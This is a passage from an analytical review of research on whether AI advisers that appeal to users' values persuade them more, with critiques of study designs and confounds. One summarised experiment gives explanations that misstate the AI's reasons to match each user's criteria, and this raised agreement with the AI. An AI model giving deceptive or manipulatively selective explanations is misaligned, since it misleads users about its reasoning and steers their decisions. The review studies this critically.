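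The ratings could miss a real backfire because many liberals started at or near the bottom of the scale and had little or no room to go lower. But the same limit means the ratings can't provide evidence that a backfire happened.

The 12 conservatives raised their ratings after talking to a chatbot that argued for cuts. But so did nine of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot, because some people change their answer when asked again. The difference between the groups is about 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −13 to +30, so there may be a modest backfire among conservatives or none. An experiment by Fisher and colleagues (2025), which Wise and colleagues also cite, suggests there is none. In that experiment, politically biased language models moved people's opinions and budget choices towards the model's side, even among people who supported the other party.

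The same table casts doubt on the claim that matching made the chatbots persuasive. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the Increase chatbot raised the share who moved towards more spending by 24 percentage points among liberals and 23 among conservatives. If the match with fiscal conservatism had made it persuasive, conservatives should have responded more. There is no sign that they did, though the groups are too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

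The paper's "value mismatch" is mostly a disagreement about policy. The Decrease chatbot was meant to appeal to careful spending, a value that conservatives tend to hold, in support of a policy that most of them opposed. Wise and colleagues inferred people's values from how liberal or conservative they said they were. Their study therefore could not distinguish people who rejected the value from people who accepted it but still opposed the policy. In the promotion example, this would be like assuming that a parent who wants the job doesn't care about family.

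### Explanations that match the user's own criteria

*Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) avoided the problem of advocacy by changing only the explanation, not the AI's advice. Its 167 participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want a second date. Participants first made decisions without help, and the researchers used these to estimate which facts each person relied on. Participants then followed the standard procedure of giving a first answer, seeing the AI's prediction with an explanation, and giving a final answer.

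Each explanation was a blend of the user's criteria and the AI's:

v = α·v_user + (1 − α)·v_AI

Here v_user and v_AI list how much weight the user and the AI give to each fact. The parameter α sets how closely the explanation follows the user's weights, from 0 (only the AI's weights) to 1 (only the user's).

Suppose the AI predicts a second date mainly from how attractive one person found the other, while the user thinks shared interests matter most. Both features are in the speed-dating records that *More Isn't Always Better* uses for the same kind of task. The blends below use invented weights.

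| α | Attractiveness | Ambition | Shared interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the AI's criteria) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1 (the user's criteria) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The prediction is the same in every row, but the weight on shared interests changes with α. At α = 0.75, for example, it is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.55. The user would read that shared interests were the main reason for a prediction that actually rested largely on attractiveness.

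Each person made 50 decisions with the AI, ten at each level of α, without knowing that the explanations had been adjusted. For income and dating, people agreed with the AI significantly more often at α = 0.75 and above than at α = 0. For dating, agreement also rose significantly at 0.25, but this may be due to chance, because the larger adjustment at 0.5 had no significant effect. The results at the higher levels are more convincing because they appeared in two tasks.

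In the reoffending task, agreement did not change significantly, but people trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with it when the explanation leaned towards their own criteria. *More Isn't Always Better* notes that people tend to rely too little on AI in this task because the stakes are high. They may have liked the reasoning but still been unwilling to let the AI decide what happened to a defendant. Yang and colleagues worry that the extra trust could turn into overreliance later, although a single session can't show whether it would. They also found that alignment made people more uniformly susceptible to the AI's influence.

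These criteria are used to forecast an outcome and are not values. A user can expect shared interests to lead to a second date without caring about shared interests at all. An explanation that cites them makes the AI look competent, because it seems to be using the right evidence. Telling the parent that turning down the promotion is good for the children makes that option look desirable. A user can have a good reason to trust an adviser who weighs evidence as they do, but an adviser who mentions the right value may have no special insight into whether the job is worth taking.

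People can become more willing to accept the same advice when the reason for it resembles their own, and that finding carries over here. Researchers could also reuse the study's design by measuring a parent's values beforehand, keeping the recommendation to turn down the job, and varying whether the explanation appeals to the value the parent ranks highest. They would still need to test the recommendation without an explanation. Yang and colleagues compared matched explanations with unmatched ones, so their results can't show whether a matched explanation is better than none.

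When the researchers revealed the adjustment and asked for opinions, 71.8% disapproved of it for high-stakes decisions. People were more willing to accept it for subjective decisions such as dating. In both cases, most wanted to be told about it. For high-stakes decisions, 95.2% thought disclosure was necessary and 64.7% thought it should be mandatory.

The participants were judging explanations that misstated the AI's reasons. A value-matched explanation can be true but selective, for example if the promotion offers both money for the children and a path to a senior post, and the chatbot mentions only one. People might object less to a chatbot that picks the true reason most likely to appeal to them, but they might also object to not knowing that it had done so.

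### Value alignment in online debates

Outside the laboratory, when one person persuades another, the two also tend to express similar values. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster who changes their mind awards the commenter a "delta", which leaves a public record of who persuaded whom. The posts date from 2013 to 2015, and both sides were people. The researchers used a language model to select posts on topics where values matter, such as moral and political issues, and to label which of 19 values from Schwartz's later theory each comment endorsed or opposed.

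Each value that both people mentioned counts as 1 for a person who endorses it and 0 for a person who opposes it. Misalignment is the average difference between the two people across these values. Suppose both people mention benevolence, achievement, security and tradition, and agree on everything except achievement. The differences are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so misalignment is 0.25.

Persuasion could be associated with low misalignment for two reasons. The commenter may have shared the poster's values all along, or may have brought up values the poster cared about as the conversation went on (reframing). To separate these explanations, the researchers took three measurements. The first compared the poster's opening statement with the values the commenter usually expressed in other discussions, to capture prior similarity. The second compared the opening statement with the commenter's first reply.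 The third covered everything the two had said by the end.

| Measure of misalignment | Coefficient | Change in the odds of a delta per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| With the commenter's usual values | −0.08 (p = 0.021) | 8% lower |
| In the first exchange | −0.10 (p = 0.30) | Not significant |
| Over the whole conversation | −0.38 (p < 0.001) | 32% lower |

Persuasion was weakly associated with prior similarity and much more strongly with alignment over the whole conversation. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh take this as a sign that both processes were at work and that successful commenters gradually emphasised values that mattered to the poster.

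The second part of that is less certain. The measure for the whole conversation includes what the poster wrote, and a poster who has been won over will probably start to echo the commenter's values, which would make alignment a result of persuasion. Successful conversations were also longer, averaging 3.8 comments against 2.6, which gave both people more chances to endorse the same things. The researchers did not adjust for length because they thought longer conversations might be part of how alignment develops. Only one of the two coefficients, −0.10 and −0.38, is significant, but the gap between them is a little under two standard errors if the estimates are treated as independent.

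A chatbot has no circle of like-minded users to draw on, so the part of the finding about reframing matters most for AI advice. The researchers found no sign that successful commenters departed further from the values they usually expressed, either within conversations or when they compared 226 commenters who had earned three or more deltas with 226 who had earned none. One might expect such a difference if adapting to the other person's values were a powerful technique. Those who changed people's minds seem to have found common ground without straying far from their usual values.

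## Do people choose and rely on an AI more when they can see its values?

People say they trust an AI more when they feel it shares their values, but there is little evidence that showing them its values makes them choose it or rely on it more. Choosing an adviser is a different decision from accepting a recommendation. The parent might reject a chatbot's advice about the promotion and still ask it about schools next month because its values seemed right. Researchers study choice and reliance by having people rate several AI advisers, pick one, or work with one for a while.

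### Value similarity and trust

The idea that people tend to trust those who share their values comes from research on public agencies. People in Colorado, for example, had more trust in the government department that manages wildfires when they felt it shared their values. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tested whether the same is true of AI agents.

Their 89 participants, aged 22 to 32, filled in the portrait questionnaire, and a program used each person's answers to rank the ten values and build five agents. One agent promoted the person's top two values, another the third and fourth, and so on. Participants then imagined entering a building to rescue a hostage. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear and a shield, then added a few sentences expressing its two values. The agent for security and self-direction,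 for instance, advised people to follow protocol and hand the kidnapper to the police, but let them choose their equipment. After hearing from each agent, participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

Contrary to the researchers' intent, participants rated the agents built on their middle-ranked values as more similar to themselves than the agent built on their top two. The researchers suspect that a general ranking of values poorly predicts what people care about during a hostage rescue, where security matters more than universalism. They also suspect that some readers saw different values in the sentences than the writers intended.

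The researchers therefore dropped the planned comparison between agents and examined how the two ratings were related. Perceived similarity and trust had a rank correlation of 0.46, and similarity accounted for 31% of the variation in trust. Predictions of trust on the five-point scale would typically be off by about 0.98 points using the similarity rating, compared with about 1.18 points without it. When participants chose one agent to take into the building, more than 72% picked the one they had rated highest on both similarity and trust.

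This correlation doesn't show that similar values cause trust. Each participant gave both ratings, one straight after the other, so anyone who liked an agent's advice may have scored it highly on both for that reason. The agents also recommended partly different actions. A participant who wanted the police involved could have preferred the agent that suggested it without thinking about its values. Of the 55 people who explained their choice, 42% mentioned values they shared with the agent, and 23% said its advice was balanced.

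The failed manipulation suggests that an AI may not seem similar to a user just because it presents itself to match their general value scores. A parent who puts family first might still want a tax adviser who cares mainly about getting the figures right.

### Explanations that show integrity

An AI can also express values about how it gives advice, such as honesty, rather than values that an option serves. Researchers often divide what makes someone trustworthy into ability, benevolence towards the person trusting them, and integrity, which means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) studied integrity with 160 people, who estimated the calories in photographed meals and chose whether to rely on themselves or on an AI agent.

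In the baseline version, the agent gave its data source, a calorie total and its answer. In the other versions, it first stated a principle, such as "I think it is important to be honest", then gave matching information. In the honesty version, it described how confident it was and which foods it was unsure about. In the transparency version, it explained how it had reached its answer, with a picture of a similar dish. In the fairness version, it warned of possible bias. For one curry, it said that the people who labelled the ingredients were all from Western countries and that none was a chef.

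The researchers wanted trust to be appropriate as well as high. They compared who was actually better at the task, who the participant thought was better, and whom the participant picked. Leaving out ties, this gives eight cases:

| Actually better | Participant thinks is better | Participant picks | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | AI | Appropriate trust |
| Participant | Participant | Participant | Appropriate trust |
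| Participant | AI | AI | Over-trust |
| AI | Participant | Participant | Under-trust |
| AI | Participant | AI | Inconsistent, good outcome |
| Participant | AI | Participant | Inconsistent, good outcome |
| AI | AI | Participant | Inconsistent, bad outcome |
| Participant | Participant | AI | Inconsistent, bad outcome |

The inconsistent cases are useful because they don't show up in a simple count of how often people follow an AI. For example, someone who picks the AI only to avoid responsibility for the answer relies on it without trusting it.

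Fairness explanations led to appropriate trust, meaning trust that matched the agent's performance, more often than honesty or transparency explanations did. But honesty explanations were better at increasing how much people felt they trusted the agent and at restoring that feeling after it dropped.

It is unclear whether the stated principles contributed to either result. The baseline explanations averaged 55 words and the others 125 to 130, and the longer ones contained warnings that would help people decide whether to rely on the AI. A warning such as "I'm unsure what this ingredient is" is useful even without a sentence about honesty before it. The study would have needed a version with the same warnings but no stated principle to test whether the principles mattered.

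### Eight dilemmas and three advisers

Park and colleagues separated what an adviser recommends from the value it appeals to, and asked which matters more when people choose an adviser. Their 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, filled in the portrait questionnaire and then read eight dilemmas in which two opposed values favoured different options. One dilemma, which set benevolence against achievement, was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation.

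For each participant, the researchers treated the option that matched the higher-scoring value as the "value-favoured" decision. Three chatbots, named AdvisorBot Blue, Green and Pink, then replied to every dilemma, and each related to the participant's values in the same way every time. The table shows what they would have told a parent who ranks benevolence above achievement. The promotion dilemma is an example from the paper and was not one of the eight used in the study, but the shares are the results across all eight.

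| Adviser | Advice to the parent | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | Turn it down, for the children's sake | 31% |
| Decision only | Turn it down, for the sake of your career | 29% |
| Reason only | Take it, for the children's sake | 40% |
| Not shown | Take it, for the sake of your career | – |

Participants saw the three replies side by side and picked the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They picked the reason-only adviser 10.1 percentage points more often than the decision-only one (95% interval 3.9 to 16.2) and 8.3 points more often than the full-match one (2.7 to 13.7).

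The 40% is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that, when asking for advice, people favour an AI that reasons from their values but recommends the opposite decision. The researchers suggest that people may want to hear an alternative, and may find it easier to consider when it appeals to something they care about. If they are right, it would be good news for anyone who worries that chatbots only tell people what they want to hear.

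### Did people choose the reason or the option?

Two of the three advisers recommended the same option, so people who preferred it were split between them. Anyone who preferred the other option had only one adviser to pick. The reason-only adviser could therefore be chosen most often even if nobody paid attention to reasons.

Suppose a share *p* of choices goes to the value-favoured option, and people who want that option pick at random between the two advisers that recommend it. The full-match and decision-only advisers then get *p*/2 each, and the reason-only adviser gets 1 − *p*. The table compares the actual result with this case and two others.

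| | Full match | Decision only | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| People choose by option alone, and 60% prefer the value-favoured one | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| The same, but three in five of those 60% prefer the matched reason | 36% | 24% | 40% |
| People pick an adviser at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The result is almost exactly what we would expect if people considered only the options themselves. On this reading, participants chose the option their values favoured by 60% to 40%, which is close to the opposite of the headline.

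Value scores predict decisions only roughly, so it is quite plausible that 40% of a person's choices would go against them. In one dilemma, a pianist wonders whether to keep playing for free at a friend's charity events. The study treated playing for free as the choice favoured by benevolence, but the friend pays other performers, so a kind person could easily think it fair to charge. In another, a boss insists on paying for dinner. The study counted insisting on paying as the value-favoured choice for anyone who scored higher on self-direction than on conformity, as the average participant did, but many independent-minded people would surely accept the meal.

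The last row of the table is the strongest support for the researchers' interpretation. If people ignored the options and judged each adviser as a whole, each adviser would get a third of the choices by chance, so 40% would be more than chance predicts. We can't tell from the data which description is right, because participants never said what they would do. If they had first answered each dilemma on their own, the researchers could have seen whether the people who picked the reason-only adviser wanted to be challenged or had found the one adviser who agreed with them.

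Comparing the full-match and decision-only advisers avoids this problem because both recommended the value-favoured option and differed only in their reasons. Participants chose the full-match adviser 1.9 percentage points more often (95% interval −3.7 to +7.2, p = 0.54). Of the 60% of choices that went to these two advisers, about 52% went to the full-match adviser (interval roughly 47% to 56%). Participants may have slightly preferred matched reasons, but a strong preference is unlikely.

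However, the participants' lack of a preference could mean either that they did not care about the reasons in the replies or that they could barely tell them apart. Before the study, 42 other people checked the replies. They correctly identified the value that a single reply appealed to about nine times in ten. But when they compared two replies that recommended the same option, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 on average, on a scale from 1 (same reason) to 5 (clearly different). Only 24% of these ratings were 4 or 5. Participants in the main study also saw such replies side by side.

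The two advisers also differed in how naturally the reason fitted the option. The full-match adviser always used the obvious argument, such as going to the party to support a friend. The decision-only adviser always had to argue for the same option from the opposing value, for instance by claiming that turning up at the party shows an ability to perform under pressure. If the less obvious arguments were weaker, even the 1.9-point lead would overstate the benefit of matching. If they were more interesting, they would have hidden a benefit. A language model rated both kinds as about equally persuasive (4.06 for the obvious arguments and 4.00 for the less obvious ones, out of 5), but people might rate them differently.

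The missing fourth reply would have helped with both problems. With all four advisers on the screen, each option would have had two, so neither would have gained from having an adviser to itself. The researchers could also have separated the two features of a reason:

- **Match with the user:** choices of the full-match and reason-only advisers, minus choices of the other two.
- **Fit with the option:** choices of the full-match and missing advisers, minus choices of the other two.

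For example, if 60% of people preferred the value-favoured option and, whichever option they preferred, 60% preferred a matched reason, the shares would be 36% for the full match, 24% for decision only, 24% for reason only and 16% for the missing fourth adviser. Matched reasons would then lead by 60% to 40%. Leaving out that adviser simplified the screen but made the most interesting result ambiguous.

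The participants' values were also rather uniform, with 107 of the 121 people (88%) ranking concern for others above personal success. In the four dilemmas that opposed these values, the reason-only adviser therefore gave most participants much the same reply, recommending the more self-interested option for an unselfish reason. It advised taking the better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics to press for better conduct from inside, and staying away from the party to be a warmer friend later. Participants preferred this adviser more strongly in these dilemmas than in the other four. People may like alternatives based on their own values, as the researchers suggest, or they may like a respectable reason for doing what suits them. The second possibility is worth testing because encouragement to lie worked better than encouragement to be honest in the die-rolling experiment.

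After the eight dilemmas, participants picked a favourite adviser and said why. Of the 95 answers that the researchers analysed, 31 mentioned that the adviser matched the person's own views. Those 31 people were split fairly evenly, with nine picking the full match, 12 the decision-only adviser and 10 the reason-only one. An adviser that shared only a person's decision could evidently seem as like-minded as one that shared their reasons.

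### From asking for advice to handing over a task

Park and colleagues then asked how participants would use the same advisers in new situations. For each of six tasks, such as apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 between charities and screening job applicants, participants chose which adviser, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act for them. They also read messages from five friends who wanted advice, and chose whether to write back themselves or let an adviser draft the reply. They never saw what the advisers would produce.

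| Role | Chose no adviser | Full match / decision only / reason only, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Consult on a personal message | 11% | 41 / 30 / 29 |
| Consult on a task that affects others | 13% | 34 / 30 / 36 |
| Draft advice to a friend | 27% | 38 / 32 / 29 |
| Send a personal message | 37% | 34 / 33 / 33 |
| Carry out a task that affects others | 40% | 32 / 34 / 34 |

The reason-only adviser lost its lead, and the gap between it and the full match shifted by 12.9 points in favour of the full match compared with the first part of the study (95% interval 5.0 to 20.6). The researchers take this as a sign that people care more about an adviser's decisions when it has a job to do.

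The shift combines the loss of an old preference with the appearance of a new one. Among the 114 people in this comparison, the reason-only adviser was 6.9 points ahead at first, and the full match was 6.0 points ahead later, though the later lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). When people chose which adviser to let act, their choices split almost exactly into thirds, as random picks would. If people had originally picked an adviser because of the option on the screen, their preference would fade once there was no option to see.

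The screens may also have drawn attention to decisions. Participants could open a recap that, according to the instructions, listed what they had said about each adviser and what each adviser had decided. The instructions did not mention reasons. Someone who relied on a list of decisions could not have told the full-match adviser from the decision-only one, because the two had always recommended the same thing.

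The rise in refusals is much clearer. Participants chose no adviser for 12% of the consulting questions, 27% of the drafting questions and 38% of the acting questions. The drafting questions involved different situations, but the consulting and acting questions used the same six tasks, so their rates can be compared directly. The gap between them is 26 points (95% interval 19.8 to 32.2). Both questions appeared on one screen, which may have encouraged people to answer them differently, but a gap this large still suggests that many people who would listen to an AI would not let it act for them.

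The study can't show whether knowing the advisers' values made people more or less cautious, because it has no comparison refusal rate from people who hadn't seen those values. The closest evidence is a comparison between participants, whom the researchers divided into thirds by how strongly they preferred one value to the other in each dilemma. Refusals to consult any adviser rose from 5% in the lowest third to 15% and 17% in the others, and refusals to let one draft a message rose from 16% to 24% and 41%. Refusals to let one act showed no clear trend.

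People with the firmest priorities were the most likely to use no adviser. If matching values attracted people, this group should have been the most eager to use the full-match adviser. The analysis was exploratory, and people with firm priorities may prefer to write their own messages, but the result does not support the idea that an AI can win them over by sharing their values.

### A chart of the AI's values

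People in these studies had to infer an AI's values from its advice, whereas value disclosure tells them directly. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosure with 73 people in India and 76 in the United States. Participants wrote two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food, a festival or a request for two weeks' leave. As they typed, the language model GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept by pressing Tab. The researchers measured reliance as the share of characters in the final text that came from the AI.

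The researchers produced a set of values for the AI by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, on matters such as the importance of family, work and religion. They asked each question at least ten times and plotted the typical answers as bar charts. Some participants saw these charts before writing, some saw them next to their own answers, and some did not see them.

| Group | What people did just before writing | Share of text from the AI | Change from the group with no chart |
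|---|---|---|---|
| No chart | Values survey | 36.4% | – |
| Chart only | Saw the AI's values | 23.8% | 35% lower |
| Survey and chart | Values survey, then saw the AI's values | 29.7% | 18% lower |
| Survey and comparison | Values survey, then saw the AI's values beside their own | 32.2% | 12% lower |

The paper reports an average reduction of about 20%, but only the chart-only group differed significantly from the group with no chart. The researchers had expected the direct comparison to work best, but it had the smallest effect. One explanation they suggest is that the comparison made the AI seem more like a person and therefore easier to trust. Another is that people found a bar chart too crude a picture of their own values. The study did not test either explanation.

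The one significant result is weaker than it looks. The test compared two groups totaling 79 people but treated their 158 texts as if each had a different author. Someone who accepts many suggestions in one text probably does so in the next. If reliance in each person's two texts correlated at 0.5, the test statistic would fall from 2.54 to about 2.07, below the threshold the researchers had set to allow for multiple comparisons. A test of all four groups found no significant difference in reliance (p = 0.127), even though it appears to have counted texts the same way.

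The groups also differed in when they answered the 15 survey questions. The no-chart group answered them before writing and the chart-only group answered them afterwards. Having just finished a survey might have made people in the no-chart group more inclined to save effort by pressing Tab. The fairer comparison is between the no-chart group and the group that took the survey and then saw the chart. In that comparison, the AI's share fell from 36.4% to 29.7%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.114).

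The chart-only group relied on the AI less in both countries, which is some evidence that the effect is real. The AI's share fell from 51% to 36% among Indian participants and from 22% to 11% among Americans. These subgroups had about 20 people each, so the sizes of the reductions are uncertain. Text similarity gives mixed support. Texts on the same subject were less alike in the chart-only group than in the no-chart group, as one would expect if people were writing more for themselves. But in the other two groups that saw the AI's values, the texts were more alike than with no chart.

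If the chart did reduce reliance, it probably wasn't by helping people spot the AI's values in its suggestions, because the suggestions showed little of them. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the 21,557 suggestions by whether they supported, contradicted or had no bearing on each of the 15 answers in the chart. For each of 13 answers, at least 85% of the suggestions had no bearing. About a third of the suggestions supported the other two, on family and leisure, and hardly any contradicted any answer. GPT-4o's labels agreed only moderately with a researcher's on a sample of 100 suggestions, but the overall pattern is probably right, since a few words about a favourite meal seldom have anything to do with authority or religion.

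The chart might have worked as a general reminder that the suggestions came from a system with its own leanings. If so, a sentence such as "This AI may not write the way you do" might have been as effective.

Gao and colleagues found that, among people who saw the chart of the AI's values, those whose own answers differed more from the AI's relied on it less, mainly when they differed on social values. We would expect this if people used the chart to decide how far the AI could speak for them. However, Indian participants relied on the AI much more than Americans did, and the published analysis did not adjust for country. If Indians' answers were also closer to the AI's, nationality could explain the link.

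The researchers could have used the no-chart group to test whether the chart explained why differences in values predicted reliance. This group had answered the same survey, so the researchers could have calculated how far its members differed from the AI too. If the difference predicted reliance equally well among people who had never seen the AI's values, the chart could not be the reason. The researchers had the data but did not run this analysis.

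The chart would not have helped the parent much. Deciding about the promotion means choosing between family and work, and GPT-4o rated both as equally important, at the top of the scale.

### When the AI describes the user's values

A chatbot may also come to seem similar to its users by learning their values and reflecting them back. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 people chatted with a chatbot called Day for a month, then compared a chart of the values it had inferred with a chart based on their own survey answers. The charts agreed moderately, with a correlation of about 0.58.

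Five of the 20 preferred the AI's chart to their own. One realised she had misread some of the survey questions, and another said she tended to choose the middle of any scale. Some participants found the AI's reasoning so persuasive that they immediately changed their view of themselves, and several noticed this. By the end, 13 of the 20 believed that AI can understand human values, though participants distinguished between understanding values and having them.

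The study was small, had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone relied on the chatbot more afterwards. But it raises a problem for research on value similarity, which usually treats the user's values as fixed and measures how close the AI's are to them. If people change how they describe their own values after reading the AI's description, similarity can increase without any change in the AI. A researcher who measured similarity only after a month of conversation could not tell whether people trusted the chatbot because it resembled them or described themselves in its terms because they trusted it.

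## What else could produce the effect?

If a parent is more likely to turn down the promotion after a chatbot adds "being there is how you look after your children", the appeal to benevolence may not be the cause. The added words also make the advice longer, may make it sound warmer, and give a reason for a recommendation that had none. The study can also influence the result, for instance if a questionnaire has just made the parent think about values. Some of these factors make value appeals look more persuasive than they are, while others hide a real effect.

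### Any reason might do

People may agree to a request more readily when it comes with a reason, even an empty one. The best-known evidence is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Two experimenters asked 120 people at a university photocopier to let them go first. Each person heard no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

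| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour (15 or 16 people per group) | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour (24 or 25 people per group) | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Popular accounts usually quote only the top row, where the empty reason did as well as the real one. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), puts the standard error of the 33-point gap between no reason and an empty one at 14 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 61 points. Across both rows, agreement was 37.5% without a reason and 50% with an empty one, a difference barely larger than its standard error of 11 points. One of the two experimenters also knew what result the team expected.

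Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result. People at the copier agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. Folkes used somewhat different requests, so it is unclear whether the original wording would work again. But even Langer and colleagues expected an empty reason to fail when agreeing takes effort, and giving up a promotion is a far bigger sacrifice than waiting for someone to copy 20 pages.

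Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanations chose it, compared with four of the ten who saw placebo explanations and four of the ten who saw real ones. With groups this small, a difference at least as large as zero versus four would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

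The placebo also had some content. People who got it read that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", with the algorithm's calculation given as the reason. All four people who then chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They were responding to a promise that people in the group without explanations had not read.

Other evidence that the mere presence of text matters is indirect. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human judges. They found that explanations of electricity forecasts made the judges more confident but no more accurate, and a test with placebo text showed that the increase came from having text at all. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations in the form of rules, pictures and ordinary language all raised people's trust scores.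 This is consistent with format hardly mattering, but all three could have contained useful information.

A poor explanation can also put people off. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible-sounding explanations that did not reflect how it worked than when it gave none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image-classification system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. The absurd reasons that Landes and colleagues tested may also have put people off.

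If any text that looks like a reason persuades people, comparing a value-based explanation with a bare recommendation will overstate the value's effect. Researchers can avoid this by adding a group that reads a placebo explanation, as Eiband and colleagues recommend. For the parent, the placebo might be "Turn it down, because that looks like the better choice for you." The value appeal will look too strong if the placebo is silly and puts people off, and too weak if the placebo persuades people by promising the best result.

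### More words and more facts

The facts in a value-based explanation can persuade people even without the value. The largest relevant study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models that were trying to persuade them. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies and measured persuasion as the difference between participants' final opinions and those of a control group, on a 100-point scale.

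Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told just to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, the strategy closest to a value appeal, did significantly worse than the instruction just to be persuasive. Personalisation added only 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), though it used people's opinions, their reasons for them and their demographics, not scores from a values questionnaire.

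The researchers also counted checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions they tested. But they did not randomly assign the number of claims. A model that offers more facts may also argue in a more organised way or sound more expert, so the facts may not account for all of the 0.3 points. The evidence for the advantage of instructing models to use facts is stronger, because the researchers assigned that instruction to models at random.

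The direction of the bias depends on what the value appeal is added to or replaces. If the chatbot adds "you will be home for dinner, and being there is how you look after your children" to a bare recommendation, the information about dinner inflates the apparent effect of the value. If it replaces facts with talk about family, a useful value appeal could look ineffective. Moral reframing could have performed poorly for this reason, since models using that strategy made fewer factual claims than those told to use facts.

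The length of an explanation could also produce the effect, regardless of its content. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people who read long explanations tended to believe them if they sounded plausible, without checking the reasoning. Longer text also takes longer to read, and the extra time might make people reconsider, regardless of what the text says. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes a hiring experiment in which participants saw no AI reasoning, a brief version or an extensive one. The reasoning appeared on screen at 20 words per second, and participants who saw none watched an "AI is thinking" animation for as long as the brief version took. This is a sensible control for time, although the animation might itself suggest that the AI was working hard.

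### Why adjusting for length does not work

Researchers often adjust their analysis for an unwanted difference between groups. This works for characteristics that people had before the study, such as age, but not for message length when the explanation itself makes the message longer.

Suppose every bare recommendation has 5 words and 50% of people follow it, while every value-based explanation has 25 words and 60% follow it. A researcher might fit the equation

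agreement = *a* + *b* × value + *c* × words,

where "value" is 1 if the message appeals to a value and 0 if it does not. The only thing the data reveal about *b* and *c* is that *b* + 20*c* = 10 percentage points. The value could account for all ten points (*b* = 10, *c* = 0), or the words could (*b* = 0, *c* = 0.5). The value could even drive people away while the extra words more than make up for it (*b* = −10, *c* = 1). All three fit the data perfectly.

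If the explanations vary between 20 and 30 words, the researcher can estimate *c* by comparing longer explanations with shorter ones. If *c* is 0.3 points per word, twenty extra words account for 6 of the 10 points, which leaves 4 for the value. But some explanations may be longer because they include "being there is how you look after your children" in full. Subtracting the effect of those words would then remove part of what the study was meant to measure. The test of length in the coffee and hotel experiments has the same limitation.

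Some types of explanation are short by definition. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) compared six types of explanation for decisions such as refusing a loan. A complete explanation lists all the causes, while a counterfactual one gives only the few changes that would have reversed the decision. Cutting a complete explanation to the length of a counterfactual one would make it incomplete, so it makes little sense to ask how the two would compare at equal length.

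Researchers have to control for length when they write the messages. They can give the comparison group a text with the same facts and about the same number of words but no appeal to a value. For example, both groups could read that the parent will be home for dinner. One group would then read about looking after the children, while the other would read a neutral remark about the evening timetable.

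### Tone and confidence

Appeals to different values tend to differ in tone. A sentence about a parent's children usually sounds warm, while one about running the department sounds brisk and confident. People could therefore prefer the benevolence version because of its tone rather than the value it appeals to.

Tone affects what people think of an explanation. In *Impact of Tone-Aware Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Okoso, Koide and colleagues, 2024), people compared pairs of descriptions written in different tones. Tone influenced almost all the ratings for hotels, including persuasiveness and trust, but fewer of the ratings for films and household products. The study did not measure people's decisions.

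In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025), participants judged the same items three times, first without an explanation, then with one in a neutral tone, and finally with one in a randomly assigned tone. Some people got the neutral tone again the third time, which shows how much answers change through repetition alone.

| Task | People | Effect of tone on decisions |
|---|---|---|
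| Rate interest in invented films | 292 | Not significant (p = 0.18) |
| Agree or disagree on a controversial topic | 338 | Significant (p = 0.002) |
| Estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending | 215 | Not significant (p = 0.95) |

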